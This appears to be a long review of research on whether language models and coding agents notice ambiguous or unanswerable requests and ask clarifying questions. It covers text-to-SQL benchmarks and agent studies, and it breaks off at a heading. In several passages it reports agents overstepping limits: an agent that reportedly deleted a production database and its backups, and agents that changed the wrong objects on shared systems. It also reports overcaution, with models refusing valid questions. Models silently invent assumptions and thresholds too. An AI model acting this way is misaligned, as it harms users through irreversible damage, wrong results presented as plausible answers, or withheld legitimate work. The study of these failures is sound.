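The main score, AllFound, is the share of ambiguous questions for which the model finds every interpretation. The best model in 2024, Llama 3 70B, scored 1.9% without examples. It strongly favored some interpretations over others. When it found at least one correct reading of a question with attachment ambiguity, 98.2% of its correct queries applied the condition to both groups. With a bias this consistent, sampled queries would often show semantic collapse.

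Liu and Erdelt tried their methods on 1,149 of these questions with Qwen3.5-122B. AllFound was 2.5% with a plain prompt, 7.2% with introspection and 13.4% with introspection and sampling together. But the combination returned an average of 6.9 distinct queries per question, and only 20.9% of them were correct, compared with 44.5% for introspection alone. AMBROSIA contains only intent-level ambiguities, so this result also can't confirm that sampling helps find implementation details.

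More recent methods do better on this benchmark. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) has the model list the choices a question leaves open before it writes any SQL. Compared with asking for a single answer, this raised the share of ambiguous questions for which the model found every interpretation by 28.9 percentage points, with no measurable loss of precision. Adding the same step to a method that searches for interpretations raised precision by 14.3 points and barely changed coverage. Listing the choices first therefore seems better than pooling many queries afterwards. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), a model trained by reinforcement learning found every interpretation for 74.1% of the ambiguous questions, with a precision of 77.5%.

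### Checking against a fixed list

Liu and Erdelt's introspection prompt gives the model no guidance on what kinds of ambiguity to look for. AmbiSQL, the system by Ding and colleagues, uses a list of seven types:

| What is unclear | Example |
|---|---|
| Table or column | The "largest" city may have the largest area or the largest population |
| Stored value | The user writes "COVID-19" but the database contains "coronavirus" |
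| Operation | "Users by registration date" may call for sorting, grouping or filtering |
| Source of a fact | Michael Jordan's height may come from the database or from the model's own knowledge |
| Context | A request for an exchange rate doesn't name the currencies or the date |
| Assumption | The question mentions an event that never took place |
| Time or place | "After the 2018 World Cup" may mean after the final or after that year |

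The prompt defines each type and gives examples. The model marks the ambiguous phrases in the question, assigns a type to each, and writes multiple-choice questions with options from the database or from general knowledge. For a question about drivers born after "the end of the Vietnam War", the options include March 29, 1973, and April 30, 1975. The user can also skip a question or type another answer. AmbiSQL then checks the clarified question again, because an answer can reveal a further ambiguity. For example, it may be unable to identify the unclear column until the user specifies the operation.

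A list like this makes the model check for problems it might otherwise overlook, but it can also direct attention away from anything not listed. None of the seven types covers joins, missing values or rounding, the gaps that introspection most often missed in Liu and Erdelt's tests. Adding them would be easy, but the model would then ask more questions about details that many users don't care about.

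Ding and colleagues provide 40 example questions for people to try but don't report how accurately the system detects ambiguities. Liu and Erdelt left the system out of their comparison because its definitions and examples give the model more help than their own prompts do. There is therefore no direct evidence on whether the list improves detection. The list's entry for false assumptions also includes questions that have no valid query under any interpretation.

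### Choosing the question that settles the most

A system that finds several ambiguities can start with the question that has the highest expected information gain, which is how much the reply should reduce uncertainty on average.

Suppose a user asks for the "top customers". The system gives a probability of 0.5 to ranking them by revenue, 0.25 to ranking by number of orders and 0.25 to ranking by profit. Uncertainty, measured as entropy in bits, is

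H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits.

If the system asks "Do you mean revenue?", the answer has a 50% chance of being yes, which leaves no uncertainty. A no leaves two equally likely readings, or 1 bit of uncertainty. The expected remaining uncertainty is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 bits, down from 1.5 bits before the question, so the expected information gain is 1 bit.

If it asks "Do you mean profit?", the probability of a yes is 0.25. After a no, the probabilities are 2/3 for revenue and 1/3 for number of orders, with an entropy of about 0.92 bits. The expected remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.92 ≈ 0.69 bits, so the question gains about 0.81 bits. Asking about revenue is therefore better. A multiple-choice question with all three options is better still, because any answer identifies the intended meaning and gains the full 1.5 bits.

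In general, the expected gain from asking about a choice X is

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − Σₓ P(x) H(Y | X = x),

where Y is the intended query and x runs over the possible answers. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation*, apply this to sampled queries. Their system has a model write several candidates with probabilities, finds the places where they differ, and asks about the one with the highest gain. It then removes the candidates that conflict with the answer, recalculates the probabilities and repeats the process until one candidate is likely enough or no differences remain.

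Their example is a request to list employees "who joined after 2020 in sales". Four candidate queries have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Only one candidate, with probability 0.2, includes the marketing department, so asking about the department gains 0.722 bits of information. The candidates also differ in the starting date and in whether they show all columns or only names and ID numbers. Each of these differences splits the probability 0.6 to 0.4, so asking about either one gains 0.971 bits.

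Qiu and colleagues tested the rule on 290 questions from Spider, a widely used set of database questions, selecting those where the model gave its best query a probability below 0.7. Choosing clarifying questions by expected information gain led to the correct result on 76.6%, compared with 73.4% for a version that treated all answers as equally likely and about 70% for choosing at random. The first two methods differ by only nine database questions. The published tables also don't give the number of clarifying questions each method asked, although asking fewer is the main reason to choose them carefully.

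Like ClarifyGPT, the system can't ask about an interpretation that none of its candidates matches. The simulated users in these tests took their answers from the correct queries, so they never misunderstood a question. *PleaSQLarify* (2026), which uses the same rule, asks about parts of the SQL query, and its designers acknowledge that this mainly suits people who know SQL.

Expected information gain also does not account for how much an ambiguity matters. In the sales example, asking which columns to show gains exactly as much information as asking about the starting date, but an extra column is easy to ignore, while a wrong date changes which employees appear. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats expected information gain as a special case of the value of information, which weighs the expected improvement in the result against the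 burden of asking. The two agree only if asking imposes no burden and reducing uncertainty is the only aim.

*AskWise* (2026) gets closer to this by running the candidate queries. In its main example, a user asks for revenue without saying whether to count all orders or only completed ones, or what amount to use for a pending order. With all orders included, the total is 100 if the pending amount is 0 and 150 if it is 50, which is evidence that asking about the amount could change the answer. The system ranks questions by how well they separate interpretations that produce different results. If all the remaining interpretations give the same result, it returns that result without asking.

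## Whether models notice that a database cannot answer the question

Some questions have no correct query, unlike most of the ambiguous questions discussed so far, where the model only had to find out which query the user meant. For example, a university database with tables for students, teachers and courses can't list the administrative staff in the engineering department. The model should say so, but it may write a query that lists the teachers instead, and the user may not notice.

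### When no query is correct

*ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) defines ambiguous and unanswerable questions by the number of queries that answer them correctly, given the database and any notes supplied with it. A question is ambiguous if there are at least two such queries and unanswerable if there are none. Two queries count as different only if they would return different results for some possible contents of the database, so writing the same query in two ways doesn't make a question ambiguous.

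Questions can be unanswerable for several reasons. The staff question needs a table that doesn't exist. A request for "grades in alphabetic notation" needs outside knowledge, because the database stores grades as numbers and nothing states which numbers correspond to an A or a B. Questions about who teaches what are also unanswerable, because the same database lists teachers and courses but doesn't link them.

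The boundary between unanswerable and ambiguous questions is less clear than the definitions make it seem. Sullutrone and colleagues call "professors in my department" ambiguous because there is one valid query for each department the user might belong to. By the same reasoning, the question about letter grades has one valid query for each possible grading scale. In practice, the two differ because users know their own department but may not know the official scale. In BIRD-Interact, the simulated user can supply a hidden formula, so a model that finds a similar gap there should ask about it.

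Researchers first treated detecting unanswerable questions as a classification problem. *Query Carefully* (Saxer, Aigner and colleagues, 2025) describes two early examples. *TriageSQL* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) trained a classifier to read a question and the database schema and assign the question one of five types, four of which can't be turned directly into SQL. Wang, Gao and colleagues studied a commercial product in *Know What I Don't Know* (2023) and found that 20% of its users' questions were problematic. They grouped more than 3,000 failed questions into six categories, and created more unanswerable questions for two of those categories by changing the tables but not the wording of the questions.

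### Making questions that have no answer

For ABISS, three open-weight models wrote questions about 22 databases from Spider and BIRD, another widely used collection. The candidate questions went through ten checks. To test whether a question was unanswerable, the models tried to write a query for it, and the researchers dropped the question if the models accepted an attempt by any model other than the one that wrote the question. For an ambiguous question, the queries for its two meanings had to return different results. Just over a third of the candidates passed, which left 5,855 questions, counting each ambiguous one twice.

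"Unanswerable" therefore means that a few models failed to find an answer. Two experts reviewed a sample and agreed with that label in 39 of 40 cases, but they judged only 83% of the reference queries for the other questions correct.

*PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from complete questions in the same two collections. GPT-5.1 rewrote each one to contain a single flaw. Of the 15,192 candidates, 2,248 passed review by a second model and then by humans, and the researchers kept 1,600. They made another 200 by keeping the question unchanged and hiding part of the schema it needed. The flaws include ambiguity and contradictions as well as missing data.

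Each of the 1,800 flawed questions has its original beside it, so the benchmark also measures false alarms, unlike many of the earlier tests.

### How often models write a query anyway

Lin and colleagues tested 16 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with three prompts. The plain prompt asked for SQL but allowed the model to return none. The cautious prompt added that the question might contain errors and told the model to check whether it was valid. The third stated that the question was flawed, which was false for the original questions. The table shows averages over all the models.

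| Prompt | Noticed the flaw | Identified the kind of flaw | Called an original question invalid | Wrote SQL for an original question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 31.9% | 31.1% | not asked | 98.8% |
| Cautious | 67.2% | 61.9% | 17.4% | 90.3% |
| States that there is a flaw | 93.1% | 79.0% | 67.9% | 52.3% |

Under the plain prompt, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, noticed only 49% of the flaws. Newer models did somewhat better, with GPT-5.4 at 26% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 42%. Responses to flawed questions were scored from 0 (a complete query) to 1 (no query), and the average was 0.18. The models must therefore have written a complete query for at least 65% of these questions, and probably for about 80%.

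As with bug reports, subtracting the false alarm rate from the detection rate shows how well models distinguish flawed questions from the originals. The difference is about 50 percentage points under the cautious prompt and 25 under the one that asserts a flaw, which made models reject more questions of both kinds. Qwen3.5-397B called 99.5% of the original questions invalid when the prompt falsely said they were flawed. Gemini 3.1 Pro distinguished the two kinds best, detecting 71% of the flaws under the cautious prompt and calling only 1% of the originals invalid.

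The models in ABISS did better, partly because every prompt described answerable, ambiguous and unanswerable questions and the right response to each. ABISS tested nine open-weight models with 7 to 125 billion parameters, as well as Claude Haiku 5.5. The models could write SQL, ask a simulated user for clarification or explain why the question had no answer. On average, their first response to 70% of the unanswerable questions was an explanation. But when a question was unanswerable because a link or outside knowledge was missing, about a third of the conversations ended with a SQL query.

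After asking a question about an unanswerable request, the models wrote SQL in 51% of conversations, compared with 24% when they had to respond to the same requests immediately. The simulated user refuses to answer questions about such requests. This refusal apparently led the models to guess, although it should have made them less likely to write SQL. A real user might instead say "I don't know either", which could have a different effect.

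### The assumptions models invent

In one flawed question from PremiseSQL, a user asks how many serious allergies a patient has. The database lists allergies but not their severity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not notice that severity was missing and searched the descriptions for the words "serious" and "severe". GPT-5.4 stated that there was no severity column and then counted all the patient's allergies, which answers a different question. ChatGLM-5.1 explained the problem and wrote no query.

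GPT-5.4's response is another case of a model noticing a gap and answering anyway. A program that runs the SQL and shows only the resulting number would hide the model's warning.

Lin and colleagues examined 8,000 failures and found unsupported assumptions like these in 73% of them, and in 91% of those where the question needed outside knowledge. In another 11% of all the failures, the model misread the information it had, for example by treating a few sample rows as the whole table. Models also make this mistake on valid questions. One question asked when Rome (spelled "Roma") hosted the Olympic Games. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to write a query because the city didn't appear in the sample rows.

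Invented assumptions made up 81% of failures under the plain prompt and 31% when the prompt stated that there was a flaw, while misreadings of the database rose from 1% to 58%. These are shares of failures, which were much rarer under the second prompt.

When models in ABISS wrote SQL for a question that depended on missing outside knowledge, they made up a threshold or limit that was not in the question or the notes in 64% of the queries. One model took a "gold badge" to mean a reputation of at least 1,000. Of these queries, 78% returned rows, so the user saw a plausible result and had no reason to doubt it.

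When the link between two tables was missing, models usually connected them another way. In the university database, for example, a model could match teachers to courses by department. The query would run, but its results would show every teacher in a department as teaching all of that department's courses.

### Which gaps go unnoticed

How often models notice a flaw depends heavily on its type. These are averages for the 16 models under the cautious prompt in PremiseSQL:

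| Flaw | Example or description | Noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction within the question | An episode that both won and lost the same award | 97% |
| The question asks for data the schema lacks | An actor's email address | 92% |
| SQL can't do the task | A forecast of next Wednesday's tweets | 90% |
| Outside knowledge needed | Which films had an Oscar nomination | 86% |
| A concept with no definition | "Impactful reviews" | 76% |
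| Missing condition | "That day", with no date given | 61% |
| Part of the schema hidden | A character's powers, with no table linking the two | 59% |
| Ambiguity | "Highest sales", by orders, quantity or revenue | 24% |
| Unclear intent | "What is the situation with their followers" | 19% |

Two of these flaws leave the model without a column or table it needs, but models detected 92% of one kind and 59% of the other. In the easier kind, the rewritten question asks for something that looks out of place, such as an email address in a film database. In the harder kind, the question fits the database, but part of the schema is missing. Models may also have memorized the full schemas, which have been public for years. The questions with hidden schema parts didn't go through the same review as the others, so a few may still have been answerable.

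Ambiguity is hard to notice when answers agree on one meaning, a problem that also affects ClarifyGPT. Sullutrone and colleagues looked at ambiguous questions on which at least five models each favored one meaning when they answered without asking. On average, 94% of those models favored the same meaning, compared with 64% if each had chosen at random. Comparing queries from several models would therefore often miss the ambiguity too.

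Saxer and colleagues wrote 80 questions that a cancer research database can't answer, ten in each of eight categories, and tested whether Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, could detect them. The model detected nearly 80% of them when given rules about when not to answer and examples of answerable and unanswerable questions. It detected almost every question about a missing column, but only half of those about a missing value and at most three of the ten that could refer to more than one column.

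A value is missing when the right column exists but doesn't contain it, as in a request for genes overexpressed in "Martian cancer tissues". The schema lists column names but not their values, so a model can't find such a gap without looking at the data.

Whether this counts as an unanswerable question is debatable. A query for Martian tissues runs correctly and returns nothing, which is arguably the right answer. Lin and colleagues take that view of the Rome question and give a model credit for writing a query that finds no rows. But an empty result can mislead a user who misspelled a name. The model could avoid this problem by running the query and reporting that the value doesn't occur in the column.

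### A separate check against the query-writer's own judgement

In PremiseSQL, the model judges the question in the same reply as it writes the SQL, so there is no separate check to compare. ABISS allows a comparison. Before some conversations, the model had to classify the question in a separate call that included definitions of all the types. In others, it started the conversation without the classification step or the definitions.

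| Questions and models | Correct type in the separate call | Right first move in the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable, all models | 85–89% | 70% |
| Ambiguous, four large open-weight models | 58–59% | 60% |
| Ambiguous, five smaller open-weight models | 36–42% | 64% |

The separate call was clearly better at spotting unanswerable questions. Showing the model its own verdict also helped it act on that verdict. When a model had correctly classified a question as unanswerable, it wrote SQL in 2% of conversations if it saw the verdict and in 10.5% if it saw neither the verdict nor the definitions.

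Some of that benefit comes from the definitions. On questions that needed outside knowledge, adding only the definitions to the conversation raised the share of acceptable explanations from 62% to 74% for the BIRD databases and from 75% to 84% for Spider. Telling the model the correct type raised the share to 94% for both.

The smaller models were more willing to ask for clarification in conversation than in the separate call. They therefore seem to do much better on ambiguous questions there, but they also asked for clarification on 22% to 27% of the answerable ones. After subtracting these false alarms, they were about as good at telling the two kinds of question apart in both settings.

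When Qwen3.8-Flash had misclassified an ambiguous question as answerable, it asked the user anything in only 0.8% of conversations, compared with 89.5% when it was given the correct type for the same questions. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the figures were 3.0% and 59.6%. These two models were the best classifiers in the test, but they were also the most likely to act on a wrong classification. Overall, the separate classification step improved the handling of unanswerable questions but not the accuracy of the SQL for ambiguous ones.

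This suggests using the check only to stop the query when it finds something wrong, without telling the model that writes the query when it judges the question to be fine. Sullutrone and colleagues didn't test this.

### Looking at the data instead of asking

Models in these tests received the schema, sometimes with a few sample rows, and couldn't explore the database. An agent that can query the database can also look there for missing information. In *TRUST-SQL*, Jian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to work without being given a schema. The agent has to query the database for its structure, list the tables and columns it has verified, try out a query and then submit it.

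Their example uses a database of Californian schools. The user wants the phone numbers of "direct charter-funded schools" that opened after January 1, 2000. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, tried this both with and without the schema. In simplified form, the two conditions were:

```sql
-- full schema supplied
WHERE charter_school = 1 AND open_date > '2000-01-01'

-- schema not supplied
WHERE funding_type = 'Directly funded' AND open_date > '2000-01-01'
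```

When it was not given the schema, the model looked up the tables, then checked which values the funding column contained and found "Directly funded". When the schema was provided, it wrote the query without this check and returned the phone numbers of all charter schools that had opened since that date, however they were funded.

The schema listed the funding column, and the model could have inspected it. But the model already had enough information to write a plausible query, and it apparently did not detect that anything was missing. The exploring model did not need to detect a gap first, because it found the value while looking through the data. An agent may therefore find more gaps if it routinely checks the columns related to a question than if it checks only when it is unsure.

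This is a single case, and on average hiding the schema doesn't help. The table gives the share of correct queries on BIRD's development set:

| Model | Without the schema | With the full schema |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 29.3% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to explore | 64.9% | 64.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 47.1% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.4% | 59.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.3% | 69.3% |

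Every model that hadn't received the training did worse without the schema. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often stopped exploring after one or two steps. The trained model did equally well with or without it. Developers therefore have no reason to withhold a schema that fits in the prompt, but it makes sense to have the model look at stored values as well.

Requiring a model to list what it has verified also makes it less likely to invent tables and columns. In a pilot test with Qwen3-8B, these inventions caused 26.4% of failures when the model could explore and answer freely. Letting it try out its query first reduced this share to 14.2%, and adding the list reduced it to 2.8%. However, errors in the logic of the query rose from 268 to 330.

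A model can also inspect a database too much, just as it can ask too many questions. When Jian and colleagues rewarded the model for finding the right tables and columns whether or not its final query was correct, it took 6.7 steps per question and got 52.7% right. When they gave that reward only if the final query was correct, it took 5.6 steps and got 64.5% right.

### Choosing between the user and the database

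An agent that can both ask and look has to choose. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, base the choice on two kinds of disagreement. Their system, PROUR, has a model propose several interpretations of what the user wants. For each interpretation *k*, it estimates a probability distribution pₖ over possible next actions. With K interpretations, average distribution p̄ and entropy H, the two scores are

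user uncertainty = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σₖ H(pₖ)

environment uncertainty = (1/K) Σₖ H(pₖ).

User uncertainty is high when different interpretations of the request lead to different actions. Environment uncertainty is high when the model would be unsure what to do even if it knew which interpretation was right.

Suppose a user asks for recent orders from New York City. The model considers two meanings of "recent", the last 30 days and the current year, and is certain which query to write for each. Both entropies H(pₖ) are 0, while the average distribution is split evenly between two queries and has an entropy of about 0.69 (using natural logarithms). All the uncertainty is about what the user means, so the agent should ask. Now suppose the user has given exact dates, but the model can't tell whether the column contains "New York City" or "NYC". Each interpretation leads to the same even split between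 two queries, so user uncertainty is 0, environment uncertainty is 0.69, and the agent should check the column.

If the first score exceeds 0.25, PROUR asks the user a question. If not, but the second score exceeds 0.20, it checks the environment. If neither score exceeds its threshold, it acts. It considers asking the user before checking the environment because what the agent needs to look up may depend on what the user meant.

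Li and colleagues tested this on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, not on SQL. Of the 19,022 steps they analysed, 89.1% involved missing facts about the environment, such as the state of a booking, and 10.9% involved something only the user knew. The proportions are probably different for database questions, but an agent that can only ask would evidently ask people for many facts that could be looked up. The table gives results with Qwen3-8B as the agent.

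| Method | Tasks completed | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 17.4% | 28.9 |
| Can only ask the user | 25.2% | 23.2 |
| Can only check the environment | 22.9% | 30.7 |
| Model chooses between them from a prompt | 25.8% | 23.4 |
| PROUR | 28.2% | 21.3 |

PROUR did best, but it beat a simple prompt by only about four of the 115 shop tasks and less than one of the 50 airline tasks, which could easily be chance. The wording of the questions mattered at least as much. PROUR uses a small model trained to write useful questions for either source, and the completion rate fell to 22.5% with the untrained version of that model.

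The scores also depend on the model generating the right alternatives. If it leaves out the funding condition under every interpretation of the question about Californian schools, both scores are zero, and PROUR goes ahead without asking or looking.

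## Whether Claude Code, Codex and similar tools ask

Developers usually use these models through products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The companies that run these tools can count the clarifying questions the tools ask during real work, while outside researchers have to test them on prepared tasks.

### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. According to the software company Cosmic, Anthropic's chart shows that Claude asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted in 7.1%.

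Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons why Claude Code stopped.

| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only about one in eight stops was a clarifying question in the narrow sense, although a choice between approaches can also settle something the request left open.

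These figures don't show how well Claude Code detects gaps, because nobody knows how many of the requests were incomplete. Complex tasks involve more decisions, so even a tool that asked at random moments would ask more often on them. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it counts as finished, and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude therefore made about 30% of the planning decisions, where a wrong guess about the user's wishes does the most damage. Users may have been happy to leave many of these to Claude.

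OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, a guide to an older model, recommends a prompt that tells Codex to make reasonable assumptions and "not end your turn with clarifications unless truly blocked". OpenAI tuned the prompt on internal tests that rewarded a bias for action, among other things, and the guide says that more clarification may be desirable in actual use. The prompt makes one strict exception, which is that Codex must stop immediately and ask the user how to proceed if it notices unexpected changes that it didn't make.

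For ambiguous tasks, OpenAI recommends Plan mode, in which Codex looks at the code and asks clarifying questions before it starts. Codex can therefore ask many questions or almost none, depending on the mode.

### From a one-line idea to a list of requirements

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, tested models on the stage before coding. A model gets a very short request, questions the user, and writes a requirement document, which lists what the software has to do.

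The 341 tasks come from three existing benchmarks and consist of 140 games, 101 websites and 100 small apps. For each task, a language model collected the requirements from the benchmark's materials, such as project descriptions, scoring rules, test cases and reference code, and recorded where it had found each one. It then reduced the requirements to a short request. Two of the researchers checked the results. On average, the full requirements document has 193 separate requirements and 2,380 tokens, while the request has 13 tokens. The shortened bug reports used by Vijayvargiya and colleagues kept far more of the original.

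GPT-5.6 Sol plays the user and answers from the full document. It takes on three personalities from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. The "expert nitpicker" gives precise answers and sticks to them, the "vague requester" leaves many details open, and the "mind changer" revises the requirements. Conversations last up to 20 rounds.

Chen and colleagues score the questions by the share that clarify at least one requirement and by the average number of requirements that each question clarifies. To score the document, a judge model marks every requirement as covered, omitted or violated. The main score is

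requirement alignment = (covered − violated) / total.

If a document covers 120 of 193 requirements, omits 60 and violates 13, it scores (120 − 13) / 193 ≈ 0.55. A guess raises the score on average if it is more likely to be right than wrong, so a model can score fairly well by guessing the usual features of such software.

| Model | Questions that clarified something | Requirements per question | Requirement alignment |
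|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.7% | 1.01 | 0.58 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26.6% | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.0% | 1.05 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.4% | 1.70 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.3% | 1.64 | 0.28 |

The models with the most productive questions wrote the worst documents. Chen and colleagues conclude that asking good questions and putting the answers together are different abilities. They may be, but both question scores are averages per question, so they don't measure how much a model learned in total. A model that asks only a few obvious questions will have a high average and still miss most of what it needs. With the vague requester, GPT-5.6 Sol typically kept asking for 14 or 15 rounds, while Gemini stopped after two or three with every type of user.

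The results depended heavily on the type of user. Averaged over the six models, 45% of questions to the expert clarified something, compared with 18% for the vague requester and 21% for the mind changer. Requirement alignment fell from 0.61 with the expert to 0.43 and 0.44 with the other two. Most simulated users in earlier experiments resemble the expert, so those experiments probably overstate how much asking questions helps with ordinary people.

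### Better questions, worse documents

Chen and colleagues then compared Claude Opus 5 with and without Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol with and without Codex. Inside the coding tools, both models asked more productive questions with all three types of user, but their documents were generally worse. With the expert, requirement alignment fell by 15.2% for Claude, to about 0.61, and by 24.0% for GPT, to about 0.64.

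Chen and colleagues suspect that instructions designed for writing and running code interfere with writing documents. OpenAI's recommended prompt fits this explanation, because it tells Codex to be very concise and to deliver working code instead of just a plan. Those instructions are poorly suited to a document that needs 193 requirements. But nobody has tested the explanation, and the Codex version in the experiment may have had other instructions.

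The tools may also have asked fewer questions. The comparison gives rates per question, not totals, so a tool that skipped the less productive questions would have higher rates but get less information from the user.

Chen and colleagues recommend having a base model question the user and write the document, and a coding tool implement it. This arrangement worked well in their coding experiment, but they didn't test Codex doing both jobs.

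### Why a document helps when nobody can answer

In that experiment, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol built the software from the request alone, from a document that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote without asking any questions, or from a document it wrote after asking the user questions. The scores use each benchmark's own scoring rules.

| Tasks | Bare request | Document without questions | Document after questions |
|---|---|---|---|
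| Games | 0.012 | 0.273 | 0.418 |
| Small apps | 0.451 | 0.543 | 0.943 |
| Websites | 0.271 | 0.384 | 0.659 |

The figures in the last column are probably too high. The simulated user answers from requirements that a model extracted partly from scoring rules and test cases, so its answers can reveal the grading criteria. The middle column is unaffected because it involved no simulated user.

A document written without the user can't add information about what the user wants. It can only make the model use what it has already learned about such software. For a simple puzzle game, a model that lists the requirements first will probably include a score, a way to lose and a restart button. One that starts coding at once has to settle these details as they come up and may leave out the restart button. The document also helps keep decisions consistent across files, and the agent can check the finished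 program against it.

Many of these unprompted decisions are right. Averaged over the six models, requirement alignment was 0.21 for documents written without asking questions first and 0.49 for those written after asking. For ambiguous database questions, listing the open choices before writing SQL had a similar benefit.

As with the intent agent, some of the improvement may come simply from the additional computation.

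### One reply or a whole conversation

*ClarEval*, from March 2026, tests 11 systems, including Codex and the open-source coding tool Aider, both running on GPT-5. The researchers made three versions of each of 750 short programming problems: one without the goal, one without technical details and one with a vague term in place of a precise one. They measured which of the annotated gaps a system asked about in its first reply, and which it covered over a conversation with a scripted user. The table shows five of the systems.

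| System | Key intentions, first reply | Key intentions, conversation | Missing details, first reply | Missing details, conversation | Average turns to clarify a detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Coder | 87% | 53% | 66% | 95% | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 85% | 75% | 63% | 93% | 1.9 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 84% | 63% | 56% | 75% | 1.7 |
| Aider with GPT-5 | 83% | 38% | 59% | 40% | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 86% | 54% | 62% | 64% | 2.4 |

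The paper reports a weak correlation of 0.32 between how well systems perform in a single reply and how well they perform over a conversation. Recalculating the correlation from the published averages for all 11 systems gives about 0.02 for key intentions and 0.59 for missing details. The link may be much stronger for details than for intentions, but 11 systems are too few to be sure.

The drop in coverage of key intentions is hard to interpret. The conversation score, as the paper defines it, counts questions from every turn, so it shouldn't be lower than the score for the first reply, but it is lower for all 11 systems. The two tests must differ in some other way. For instance, the scripted user sometimes introduces new ambiguities, which would give a system more to ask about.

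GPT-5 Coder on its own recovered more missing details than Codex or Aider. Chen and colleagues found the opposite, although the underlying models may not be identical. In Fang and colleagues' test with a small Qwen model, Claude Code and OpenHands also found few of the gaps. So the evidence that coding tools improve a model's questions is weak.

Every request in ClarEval was ambiguous and the instructions encouraged questions, so the results can't show how often the tools ask needlessly. They do show that GPT-5 Coder tended to put several questions in one message, which interrupts the user only once, while Qwen2.5-Coder often asked one question, waited for the answer and only then identified the next gap.

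### Incomplete instructions on live systems

A wrong guess on a live system may be impossible to undo, unlike one about a puzzle game, which is easy to fix. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at the company PocketOS in which an agent working on a test environment reportedly deleted the production database and its backups.

Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting old branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each one draws on a documented incident, a security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool. The requests are harmless, but the wording varies in three ways:

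- The intended action has four levels of clarity, from a full statement to one with little context.
- The target also has four levels, from a unique name to a phrase like "the old one" when several objects fit.
- The possible damage has two levels, with the action affecting either a contained area or a shared or production system.

This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task and 2,208 requests in total. The environment and the correct action stay the same across all 32. The agents work in isolated containers and can run commands without approval.

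A program compares the system before and after each run. A run counts as a safe success if the agent did what the user intended and nothing else. It counts as an overstep if the agent changed the wrong object or did more than the task required, for example by using too broad a command on the right object. If the agent didn't act, a language model checks whether the agent asked a question in its final message.

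| Tool and model | Safe success | Overstep | Ended with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

OpenCode is an open-source coding agent that works with many models. According to the paper's abstract, the agent overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but that counts only runs in which it acted. Over all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%.

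An unclear target hurt results by far the most. Among runs where the agents acted, 67.9% were safe successes when the target was uniquely named, compared with 8.6% when it was vaguest. The agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake would affect a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

The agents also asked questions more often as the target became less clear, but hardly more often when a mistake would do more damage. Ji and colleagues explain that a missing target gives the agent a specific question to ask, such as which branch the user means, while danger alone doesn't. Even so, a careful operator would ask more readily when a wrong guess can't be undone.

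Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, perhaps because Codex makes it easier to ask the user. But it overstepped just as often in both tools, and its share of safe successes was about ten percentage points lower in Codex. The extra questions apparently replaced correct actions and runs that ended with only a plan, rather than harmful guesses. Since each run ended when the agent asked a question, the benchmark doesn't measure how many of those tasks would have succeeded with an answer.

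These rates probably don't apply to the strongest current models, since Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small and fairly old. Gaps in the request also don't explain every overstep. Even when the request uniquely named the target, agents went beyond the necessary scope in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted. The problem was worst in tasks that changed shared systems, such as traffic routing or alerts, where a small change can affect much more than the object the user named.

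### The case against asking often

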